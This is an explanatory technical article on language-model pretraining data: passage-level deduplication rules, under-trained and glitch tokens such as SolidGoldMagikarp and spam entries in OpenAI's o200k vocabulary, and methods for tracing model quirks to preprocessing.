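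Nobody has yet shown that translations harm a large model in this way. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with at most 344 million parameters, too few to recognize translations reliably, so they used exact repeats as a substitute, which they call a worst case. Limited pools of documents barely affected their smallest models but clearly hurt the larger ones, which fits the theory but doesn't test it on translations. Removing translations would also have drawbacks, because they presumably help a model connect one language with another and may make up much of the available text in languages with little on the web.

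### How many copies of a passage to keep

A common rule for repeated passages is to keep exactly one copy, whether the passage is a cookie notice or a famous quotation. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what was still repeated in FineWeb-Edu after document-level MinHash. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11% of the text and were mostly menus, licenses and advertisements. Lines that occurred two to four times made up 22% and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and updated versions of a page.

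Their rule is based on a side effect of the way most pipelines handle large corpora. A suffix array for a whole corpus is too expensive, so developers split the corpus into parts, or shards, and search each one separately. The *Olmo 3* pipeline used 56. Copies in different shards never meet. If a passage has C copies scattered at random over N shards, and the program deletes it wherever a shard contains two or more, the expected number of survivors is

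g = C (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

Rare repeats mostly survive, and very common ones mostly disappear. Wang and colleagues considered this a sensible pattern that pipelines had arrived at by accident. They counted copies across the whole corpus instead and used the formula as a deliberate rule, with N set to 33.3. They also made the rule stricter for longer passages, so that for a passage of L characters it keeps

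1 + (g − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512)

copies, rounded up. The rule gives these numbers:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 100 characters long | Kept if 400 characters long | Kept if 512 or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A final step restores deletions shorter than 100 characters, so that pages don't fill up with small gaps.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on 295 billion tokens from each version of the corpus and averaged eight benchmarks:

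| Deduplication | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original corpus | 51.89 |
| Documents, by MinHash | 51.51 |
| Documents, then one copy of each passage | 52.14 |
| Documents, then a suffix array in shards | 52.79 |
| Documents, then the new rule | 52.90 |
| The new rule alone | 52.92 |

The new rule scored 0.76 points higher than keeping one copy, with the same method of finding passages. Its lead over the suffix array was about a tenth of a point, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs. Document-level MinHash removed 84% of the tokens but didn't raise the score, which is consistent with FineWeb's result.

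Developers who publish a corpus can let each user decide whether to remove duplicates. The pipeline for scanned books in *Institutional Books* (2026), for example, generally marks repeated paragraphs and leaves them in place.

### What copies do to a model's answers

Deduplication reduces verbatim recall but doesn't end it. When Lee and colleagues prompted their models with the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on ordinary C4 reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated C4 did so less often, but still more often than for documents that never had duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that text with at least 408 copies in the original C4 remained unusually easy to extract from the models trained on deduplicated data, probably because the deduplication programs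 had missed some near copies. A developer who finds a model reciting a passage should therefore search the final corpus for both exact copies and variants.

How well deduplication removes personal data depends heavily on the unit of comparison. If a clinic prints a doctor's mobile number at the foot of 500 different pages, document-level deduplication keeps all 500 copies. A search for repeated passages removes most of them, but only if the footer meets the search's minimum length. With a 50-token minimum, the search would miss a 20-token name and address that recurs in different sentences. Deduplication also doesn't remove a medical record that appears only once. A model is unlikely to reproduce such a record in random samples, but Lee and colleagues stress that text of this kind should not be in the corpus at all, so developers need a separate step to remove it.

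Deduplication also affects how much weight each fact and phrasing carries. If 200 newspapers print the same agency report, it outweighs 200 to 1 a blog post that contradicts it, unless the pipeline keeps only one copy, in which case the two count equally. FineWeb's method gives extra weight to pages that stay online for years, which probably favors reference pages over news, but also favors old errors that nobody corrected. Kandpal and colleagues note that a model may need repetition to learn the facts behind questions it can answer only from memory.

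Passage-level deduplication can separate a fact from its context. Quotations often appear with the same line of attribution, and Lee and colleagues warn that if the repeated line is removed, a model could learn the words without their source. Deduplication can also remove distinct figures. Wang and colleagues replace all numbers with a placeholder when they compare passages of ordinary prose, so two notices that differ only in a price or a date count as copies, and the rule may delete one of the two figures.

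None of these studies measured such effects on facts and attribution. A direct test would be to train models on the same pages with different numbers of copies of chosen statements, then ask them about those statements in different wording. Repetition can also affect the tokenizer's vocabulary. If developers fit the tokenizer before removing duplicates, a spam phrase that is repeated often enough can become a single token.

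## Under-trained tokens and the match between tokenizer and corpus

Developers fit a tokenizer to a sample of text, freeze its vocabulary and then train the model, often on different text. Some vocabulary entries may therefore occur rarely or never in training, which leaves the model little or no data for learning their embeddings. These entries are called under-trained tokens. When one appears in a prompt, the model may treat it as something else. The software developer Simon Willison describes how GPT-4, told to repeat the string " davidjl" with its leading space, wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead.

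Researchers call a vocabulary entry a glitch token if it makes a model's output inconsistent with its input. Under-training is only one possible cause, and much of the disagreement about how common glitch tokens are comes from confusing them with under-trained tokens.

### How an entry goes untrained

The simplest cause is a mismatch between the text used to fit the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers may fit the tokenizer before filtering the corpus, or borrow a tokenizer fitted to other data. A phrase that was common enough to get its own token can then be missing from the training data. A single file can be enough to create such a token, because BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open coding model, to one document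 that illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating a string of mock Latin. Processing errors can also add tokens to the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", possibly because a script turned line breaks, which programmers write as \n, into the letter n.

BPE also leaves unused tokens in the vocabulary, because it builds long tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones. In the toy corpus of "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs", the first two merges created "ug" and "un". After seven merges, each of the five words is a single token, so a model trained on this corpus would never see "ug" or "un".

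Other entries can never come out of the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo look for these by decoding each entry to text and encoding the text again. If a different token comes back, the entry is unreachable. Such an entry wastes space, but ordinary text can't trigger it. Cohere's Command R models had over 1,400 unreachable emoji that developers had added by hand, and the embeddings for these emoji showed no sign of training. StableLM 2 inherited a tokenizer with entries for multi-digit numbers, but it never uses them because it splits every number into single digits first.

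### The case of SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is the name of a Reddit user. Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow publicized these tokens in 2023, and their *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary to r/counting, a forum whose members post ever larger numbers. The " davidjl" token probably has the same origin, since a user called davidjl123 posted there 163,477 times.

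People disagree about how such names could enter the vocabulary and then be missing from training. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is also a token, suggested that OpenAI had fitted the tokenizer to text full of mass-posted abuse about him, and that someone removed this text before training. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's GPT-2 paper mentions no such earlier dataset, and that the junk in the vocabulary looks as though it came from the final training text.

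Token counts from a public corpus help distinguish between the explanations. The blog post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives the frequency of many tokens in OpenWebText, a re-creation of GPT-2's training data. BPE numbers its entries in the order it creates them, so entries with neighboring numbers were created at almost the same time.

| Token | Number in the vocabulary | Occurrences in OpenWebText |
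|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 |
| " practitioner" | 32110 | 9,942 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42089 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 | 0 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42202 | 0 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43453 | 0 |

" practition" is clearly a leftover fragment. Longer tokens absorb almost every use of it, and the 13 exceptions are mostly misspellings and the word "practitioning". This can't explain the count of zero for " SolidGoldMagikarp", because that token isn't part of any longer one. "GoldMagikarp" isn't purely a fragment either. Reddit puts "u/" directly before a username, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The count for "GoldMagikarp" is also zero, which suggests that the username is missing from OpenWebText both with and without a preceding space.

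However, the re-creation may lack pages that OpenAI had. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which other developers built with GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 trained on the username and later models reused its vocabulary but not its training text. This doesn't require anyone to have removed the username from the data. The blogger also doubts that developers excluded most glitch tokens from training. Developers may have removed particular names, such as Maxwell's, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

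The embeddings of glitch tokens lie at every distance from the average of all embeddings, and common tokens such as "advertisement" are as close to the average as many glitch tokens. The researchers who found the glitch tokens therefore rejected an early theory that untrained embeddings stay near the average and that this position causes the strange output.

### Finding the tokens in a trained model

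Developers who have the corpus can find under-trained tokens by counting how often each token appears in it. Land and Bartolo developed a method that needs only the model's weights. They first set aside vocabulary entries that are unreachable or contain only part of a character, then look for embeddings that show little sign of training.

In most models, a token's input embedding receives updates only when the token occurs in the training text. Otherwise, only weight decay can change it, by shrinking it slightly at every step. In a hypothetical model where weight decay shrinks an unused embedding by 0.003% per step, the embedding would be about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. A very short embedding therefore suggests that the token did not occur in the training text.

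Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them. Every training step then affects every token, because the model has to assign low probabilities to all the tokens that don't come next. This pushes tokens that never come next in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and compute for each token i

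distance = 1 − (E_i · u) / (|E_i| |u|)

where E_i is the token's embedding. A small distance means that the token resembles the unused ones.

They then take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and use three prompts to try to make the model write each token. One prompt shows about twenty examples of a device repeating its input exactly. They count a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

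The developers of the open model OLMo v1.7 supplied token counts from its training data, and the embedding measures tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens. Of these, 175 were in the most suspicious 2%, so testing only that 2% misses few of the severe cases. The 1% threshold is strict, since it excludes a token that the model gives a probability of 5%, even though the model will usually fail to write it. Across most models, confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

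### One vocabulary, several corpora

Several developers have used the same tokenizer for models trained on different text. If mismatch is a major cause of under-training, models trained on the tokenizer's own corpus should have fewer under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo found this pattern:

| Model | Text behind the tokenizer | Text behind the model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | The Pile | The Pile | 10 |
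| Pythia 6.7B | The Pile | The Pile | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | The Pile | A different corpus | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-2's web text | Probably the same text | 67 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GPT-2's web text | A different corpus | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's web text | A different corpus | 200 |

OLMo has about 13 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Pythia, although the two models are almost the same size and have nearly identical vocabularies. Size matters because larger models tend to handle rare tokens better. For example, Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B has 800. This makes the result for GPT-J more convincing, since it has three times as many as GPT-2 XL despite being larger.

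The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because OLMo and Pythia differed in other ways. Their developers applied weight decay to embeddings differently, which could change how badly a model handles rare tokens. The software differed too. Over 200 entries for runs of spaces and line breaks were unreachable in OLMo's tokenizer, although many of them had occurred in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a tokenizer library. An ablation would train two otherwise identical models with the same tokenizer, one on the text the tokenizer was built from and one on different text.

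Even so, mismatch probably accounts for most of OLMo's 178 severe failures, and leftover fragments cause few. In the table, only 10 to 14 tokens fail when the corpus matches the tokenizer, and the published examples are fragments such as "FFIRMED" and " affidav". The proportions will differ in other vocabularies, and these counts leave out unreachable entries.

### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

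OpenAI introduced o200k, a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, with GPT-4o and kept using it through GPT-5. Many of its longer Chinese entries are advertising phrases from gambling and pornography sites, such as "天天中彩票" ("win the lottery every day"). In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), twelve native speakers classified the longer entries with the help of Google searches. The searches matter because some of the phrases look innocent. For example, "青青草" means "green grass" but is also the name of pornographic software.

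The paper's abstract describes more than 23% of the long Chinese tokens as pornography or gambling, but its tables give different figures. Among 3,920 tokens of two or more characters, 20% are pornography or gambling, and 23% fall into one of five suspect classes, which also include unofficial game servers and video sites. The paper defines "long" as more than two characters, and pornography and gambling make up 41% of those tokens.

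The other vocabularies that Zhang and colleagues checked contain far fewer suspect tokens than the 773 in o200k. They found 48 in Qwen's, 17 in DeepSeek's and none in GPT-4's. A classifier labelled the tokens in most of these vocabularies, and it was sometimes too strict, such as when it marked "sexual disease" as adult content. The zero for GPT-4 is weak evidence of a cleaner corpus, because its vocabulary can't have many Chinese tokens of this length. Llama 3's vocabulary extends GPT-4's and has only about 104 of them.

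Models that use o200k handle these tokens badly. The table shows how often four OpenAI models could repeat and explain them, compared with ordinary Chinese tokens:

| Model | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats suspect tokens | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains suspect tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (older vocabulary) | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
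| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% | 91.4% | 39.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens and repeats them perfectly, so the problem with repeating them comes from encoding each phrase as a single token. The difficulty in explaining the phrases comes partly from their content, since GPT-4 Turbo also did worse at explaining the suspect ones.

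### From a token's number to the training data

Zhang and colleagues go further and estimate how much spam OpenAI trained on. BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so a token's number says something about its frequency. They fitted tokenizers to open corpora and modelled the frequency of token number i as

F(i) = e^a × i^b

where a and b come from the fit. As a test, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. A direct count gave 2.14%.

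They then applied the formula to token 185,946 in o200k, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. Because the name is only a tiny part of any page that mentions it, they scaled the figure up to whole pages and estimated that such pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and fitted a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its number in o200k.

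This check is incomplete because the estimate is a share of Chinese text, and the Pile is mostly English. A token's number depends on how common it is in the whole mixture. Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好" ("hello"), but the two tokens' numbers are almost equal, so the formula should give them nearly equal frequencies. The factor of 2.6 seems to come mostly from weighting each token by its length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

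The larger assumption is that the text used to build the tokenizer resembles the text used to train the model. The vocabulary is strong evidence that spam was common in the tokenizer's text, but it can't show what OpenAI did with that text afterward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the estimate. The models' poor performance is a reason for doubt, because a model trained on a phrase many times should be able to repeat it.

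Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later training. Their only evidence is a news page in mC4 that contains one gambling phrase 67 times. OpenAI may instead have removed most of the spam after fitting the tokenizer, or fitted the tokenizer to a sample never meant for training. Duplicates may also have contributed, since copied spam inflates the counts that BPE uses. OpenAI has not published enough to decide between these explanations.

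### Testing whether GPT-5 had seen the phrases

OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights let outsiders examine embeddings for the o200k vocabulary. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke measured the length of every embedding and found a group of about 936 very short ones, which he took to be tokens that never occurred in training. One reader objected that developers usually exempt embeddings from weight decay, which would otherwise shrink the unused ones. Land and Bartolo found that practice varies. Even without decay, unused embeddings could stand out if all embeddings started short and the unused ones never grew.

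The spam tokens were not in this group. Many had embeddings about as long as those of common English words, which Finke could not fully explain. He therefore tested the models' behavior by asking GPT-5, its two smaller versions and both gpt-oss models to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name its language, four times per model. Of the 49 entries in his published table, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. All five models failed on eleven. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the questions were answerable.

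Finke concludes that OpenAI trained on the tokens that the models recognized, and that many of the others probably never occurred in the training data. The first conclusion is fairly convincing, because a model receives each of these phrases as a single unit with no visible characters and can hardly translate one consistently without having learned something about it. But we can't tell from the answers where the text came from. The models more often recognized tokens with more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). This could mean that OpenAI trained on spam stored there, or on lists of phrases for moderators to block, or only that those phrases are more common everywhere.

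The negative half is weaker, because a model may see a token several times without learning to translate it. In Finke's opening example, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The answer was wrong but close in meaning, which suggests some exposure to the token. The long embeddings also suggest exposure, because if all embeddings started out short, these must have changed during training. Finke chose the tokens by embedding length in gpt-oss, so his results don't estimate what share of all the spam tokens OpenAI trained on.

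### Why GlitchPatch counts so many more

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used a much broader test. They asked ten models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it character by character and give its length. An entry counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks on it.

| Failure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
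| Repeating or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Any of the three | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of a vocabulary of the same size. That share is about one-fortieth of the GlitchPatch figure. They tested only 2% of the vocabulary, so they could not have found more than 2,540, but the check on OLMo suggests that testing the rest would have added few. The studies differ mainly in what they counted as failure. Land and Bartolo gave the model many chances to produce each token and counted only near-total failure. Tang and colleagues gave one instruction and required an exact match, so a model that usually writes a close variant would fail. They also included vocabulary entries that hold only part of a character. Their spelling and length tests then nearly doubled the total for Llama.

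Failing to spell a token doesn't prove under-training. A model receives a token as one embedding, not as letters, so it has to learn the spelling indirectly from other text. It can use a word correctly without having learned how to spell it. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but fails on about 6,000 fewer entries. Because the two models come from the same family, differences in how often each token occurred in training are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The larger model is probably better at the tasks.

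Tang and colleagues point out that every model gave the right length for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so a general inability to count doesn't fully explain the failures. But long tokens are harder to count than short ones, however often they occur in training, so showing that a token is under-trained also requires evidence from training counts or embeddings.

### When the errors do harm

Glitch tokens matter little on ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in 1.9% of the questions from four standard benchmarks. Their repair applied to 489 questions across the ten models and changed the result on only seven, improving five and worsening two.

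The risk is concentrated in names, identifiers and other strings that a model must copy exactly. In one study, the token "fortawesome" led a model to describe a game about building forts, while "fort awesome" led it to the icon library of that name. The study also tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models. The models correctly copied a sentence containing the token 39.5% of the time, and correctly used the token as a variable or function name 52.6% of the time. The study didn't run the same tests on normal tokens, so some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

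Such an error is dangerous when a model passes its output to a tool. If an agent misreads a username, it may look up or delete the wrong account, and the output may look normal. Asking the model to check its own work may not help. Land and Bartolo asked models to reformat a list of passwords without changing them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o altered many of the strings and then either could not tell the original from the altered version or began repeating themselves. In GPT-4o, one Chinese character appeared to trigger the marker that ends a text, which would cut an answer short. Software that compares identifiers before and after the model handles them would catch such errors more reliably than the model.

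Glitch tokens also help outsiders infer how a company built its model. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with a leak suggesting that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 70B. Shared failures like these are good evidence of a shared tokenizer or base model. Glitch tokens are only a starting point for claims about what a company trained on, because those claims depend on the assumptions behind the estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

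### Prevention and repair

Preventing under-trained tokens takes little work if developers do it before pretraining. They can fit the tokenizer to a sample of the final corpus, after filtering and deduplication, and apply the same normalization to the tokenizer's text, the training text and users' input. But they can't finish the tokenizer until they have settled the rest of the pipeline, and a late change to the data mixture may require a new one. After fitting the tokenizer, they should count how often each entry appears in the tokenized corpus and run the decode-and-encode test for unreachable entries. Land and Bartolo also recommend checking the embeddings after a small training run, and suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count.

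Deleting bad entries afterward can break good ones, because BPE may need the bad entries to build them. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules behind every glitch token in two models. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, respectively, so the total number of failures rose in both models. For example, without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure".

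GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the model alone. It replaces a glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same text, just before the model reads it. To choose the replacement, the developers test up to eight ways of splitting each glitch token on 12 prompts and score each split by

score = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed − 0.02 × added / 8

Here "fixed" is the number of prompts the model originally failed and now passes, "broken" is the number it originally passed and now fails, "passed" is the number it originally passed, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose a model passed six prompts with the original token, and splitting that token into three pieces fixes five of the others. The score is 0.41. If the split also breaks one prompt, the score drops to 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. A replacement must also pass seven more prompts.

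The results below, averaged over the ten models, compare GlitchPatch with three repairs that work inside the model. Preparation times are for eight A100 processors.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal activity while the model runs | 24.63% | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 4.3 hours | none |
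| GlitchCleaner | A small added network | 70.73% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The last figure is based on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token to replace. GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so the study's report that it broke none follows from the design. A more informative test used questions about normal words next to a replaced token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

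The 85.10% is the share of tokens that pass all three tasks after replacement. It doesn't mean that 85% of glitch tokens were under-trained, because splitting any long token exposes more of its letters and makes it easier to spell. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no usable split, so the method can't repair them. Developers have to rebuild the list of replacements after every fine-tuning run or vocabulary change, because a split that works for one version of a model may fail for the next.

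## Testing whether a quirk comes from preprocessing

Glitch tokens are unusually easy to trace, because the suspect is a single numbered entry in a vocabulary. Most quirks have several possible causes. If a chatbot reads "1½ kg of lamb" as eleven halves of a kilogram, its developers may have normalized the corpus with NFKC. But the fault could also lie in the tokenizer, in post-training or in the app that passes on the user's message. Five checks narrow this down, starting with the cheapest:

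1. Reproduce the quirk and measure how often it occurs.
2. Check whether the base model, the version that exists before post-training, shows it too.
3. Search the corpus for text that could have caused it, or search a similar corpus if the real one is secret.
4. Change one preprocessing step, retrain small models with several random seeds and compare them.
5. Repeat the comparison at a second model size.

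The first three steps produce a suspect, and the last two test whether it is the cause.

### Reproducing the quirk

A chatbot's replies vary at random, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of how common a behavior is. In July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, sometimes answered a nearly empty message by writing an entire document. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, the blogger Austin (2026) measured this with about 1,370 calls to the model. Ten identical messages of three dashes got replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

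Austin then varied the message and the settings. Replies averaged 1,326 tokens when the message was three dashes, which make a divider in Markdown, but only 96 tokens when it was two dashes, which don't. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, mattered even more. Without one, the model wrote a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 tries. "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference (9 of 12), but a prompt explaining that the model was chatting with a user brought the count to 0 of 24. That doesn't prove the behavior had stopped, since a true rate of 12% would give no documents in 24 tries about one time in 20.

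For the fraction error, a tester could write the same recipe with "1½", "1.5" and "11⁄2", then send each version both directly to the model and through the app. If "1½" causes an error only through the app, the error probably comes from the app altering the message, not from the corpus.

### Checking the base model

Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the tester has to rewrite the prompt as an unfinished document, such as "The recipe takes 1½ kg of lamb. For twice as many people, use". If the base model makes the same mistake, post-training didn't create it.

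If only the finished model makes the mistake, post-training is the more likely cause, but preprocessing could still be responsible. Post-training can reverse an effect of the corpus, as it did for the models trained on some 4chan text. The two stages also overlap, because some developers add instructions to the last phase of pretraining.

### Searching the corpus

Three open tools make this step practical:

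| Tool | Text it covers | What the user enters |
|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Open corpora, including the Pile and the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 | A phrase, matched as tokens |
| infini-gram mini | The Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025 | A phrase, matched as bytes |
| OLMoTrace | All the training data of several models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | A model's reply |

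Infini-gram uses a suffix array, as some deduplication programs do. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 7% of the usual size, which let them make 46 terabytes of text searchable.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's reply that occur word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the least likely stretches, measured by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It also searches post-training data, so a match can show which stage of training included the text. In one example, a line of arithmetic from a correct answer appeared in the post-training data. Willison notes that the tool also works with Olmo 3.

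The counts are easy to misread. A search engine that is down returns nothing, just as it does when a phrase is absent, so Nik Khah (2026, *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*) began every batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which should return matches. Exact searches miss copies with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break, so their counts are minimums. Infini-gram matches tokens, so a capital letter or a leading space changes the count. *Counting Clues* (2025) therefore combined several forms of each term.

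Small edits can defeat OLMoTrace as well. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the identifiers in code broke the long matches. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a ranking metric.

For the fraction error, the tester would search for both "1½ cups" and "11⁄2 cups". If the first is missing and the second is common, a step in the pipeline almost certainly applied compatibility normalization.

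When the corpus is secret, an open one can serve as a proxy, but text frequencies may differ between the two. Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences from six famous novels occurred in the pretraining corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia, and the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about 100 times in OLMo 2's corpus and 10 times in Pythia's. Counts for a more varied set of texts would probably agree better. A proxy also shows only what text was on the web, not whether a company normalized it or filtered it out.

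Even an accurate count of how often a text appears in the training data is weak evidence of a cause. Nik Khah ran each sentence through an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size to see whether the model whose training data contained it more often predicted it better. Within each novel, the rank correlation between the difference in exposure and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters, and exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Sentences with more than about a thousand copies were easier to recognize as training text, but they are famous lines common in both corpora, so the comparison can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

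Finding 50 copies of an odd phrase in the training data doesn't explain why a model uses it. A normalization fault, by contrast, alters the same characters in a vast number of documents, so the model could learn the pattern without memorizing any of them.

Influence functions come closer to establishing cause, though they only estimate how much each training document shaped a particular answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes a project that uses them. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding to run over trillions of tokens. If the evidence suggests that a quirk comes from later training instead, researchers can examine post-training data where developers publish it. Ai2 (2026) reports that the company Goodfire traced unwanted behavior this way.

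### How many seeds to train

To test the effect of NFKC, a developer would prepare the same extracted pages twice, once with NFC and once with NFKC, and train otherwise identical models on each version. Normalization also changes the text that the filters score and the counts used to build the tokenizer, so the developer must decide what else to hold fixed. Keeping the same pages and tokenizer isolates the direct effect of changing the training text, while rerunning the later steps for each version measures the total effect.

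The main outcome should measure the quirk directly, such as accuracy on recipes with fractions. The same recipes with decimals make a good control, because if both scores fall, the damage isn't specific to fractions.

Two models trained on the same text still differ, because the random seed sets their starting weights and usually the order of the text. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and each version gets n seeds, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

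standard error = s √(2/n)

Suppose NFKC really lowers the fraction score by 0.5 points, and s is 0.4:

| Seeds per version | Standard error | 0.5 ÷ standard error | Ratio needed for significance | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the worse version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 4.30 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 41% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 75% | 0.3% |

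The fourth column gives the usual 5% cut-off for a t-test, which estimates s from the runs themselves. Two seeds per version are too few to tell the versions apart, and the worse one will appear better about one time in nine. Five seeds are barely enough even if the developer already knows s from many earlier runs. The cut-off would then be 1.96, which the expected ratio of 1.98 only just exceeds, so the test would detect the difference about half the time. Raising that chance above 80% takes about a dozen seeds per version.

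Real variation can be larger. The lower of the two standard deviations in the extractor trials by Li, Gardner and colleagues was 0.7. At that level, detecting a half-point difference with the same reliability takes more than 30 seeds per version. Adding test questions helps only up to a point, because it can't remove real differences between training runs.

Testing many preprocessing steps also raises the risk of a false positive. If a developer tests six steps that have no effect on the quirk, each at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will appear to matter. The developer therefore needs to repeat any promising result with new seeds, a second learning rate, and a second model size.

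### Following a dialect gap through the stages

Language models solve reasoning problems less accurately when the problems are in African American English than in Standard American English. To find the source of this gap, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gave models both versions of the same problems and examined one stage at a time.

Yang first considered tokenization as a possible cause of the accuracy gap. In a set of tweets paired with standard rewrites, the African American English versions needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word. Yang then had nine instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, read the problems one character at a time. If the way the tokenizer splits a prompt caused the gap, it should have narrowed, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect, because at least eight would have to move the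 same way to pass a simple sign test. But the result gives no sign that splitting the prompt is the main cause.

Yang next examined the nine base models. All of them assigned a higher loss to the African American English versions, by an average of 0.56 per token. Yang also measured how closely the gradients of two texts matched, as Kazdan and colleagues had done for translations:

| Texts compared | Gradient similarity |
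|---|---|
| Two unrelated problems, both in Standard American English | 0.57 |
| The same problem, with 15% of its characters deleted in one version | 0.36 |
| The same problem, in the two dialects | 0.35 |

Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text, but the measurements support a narrower claim. A gradient depends on wording and spelling as well as meaning, and two unrelated problems in standard text share many wording and spelling conventions. Similarity between gradients also doesn't measure how quickly a model learns.

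Reward models, which score replies during post-training, were the last possible source to check before the finished model. Eight of the ten that Yang tested had a statistically detectable preference between dialects, but it was small and varied by subject. On average, they favored Standard American English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning.

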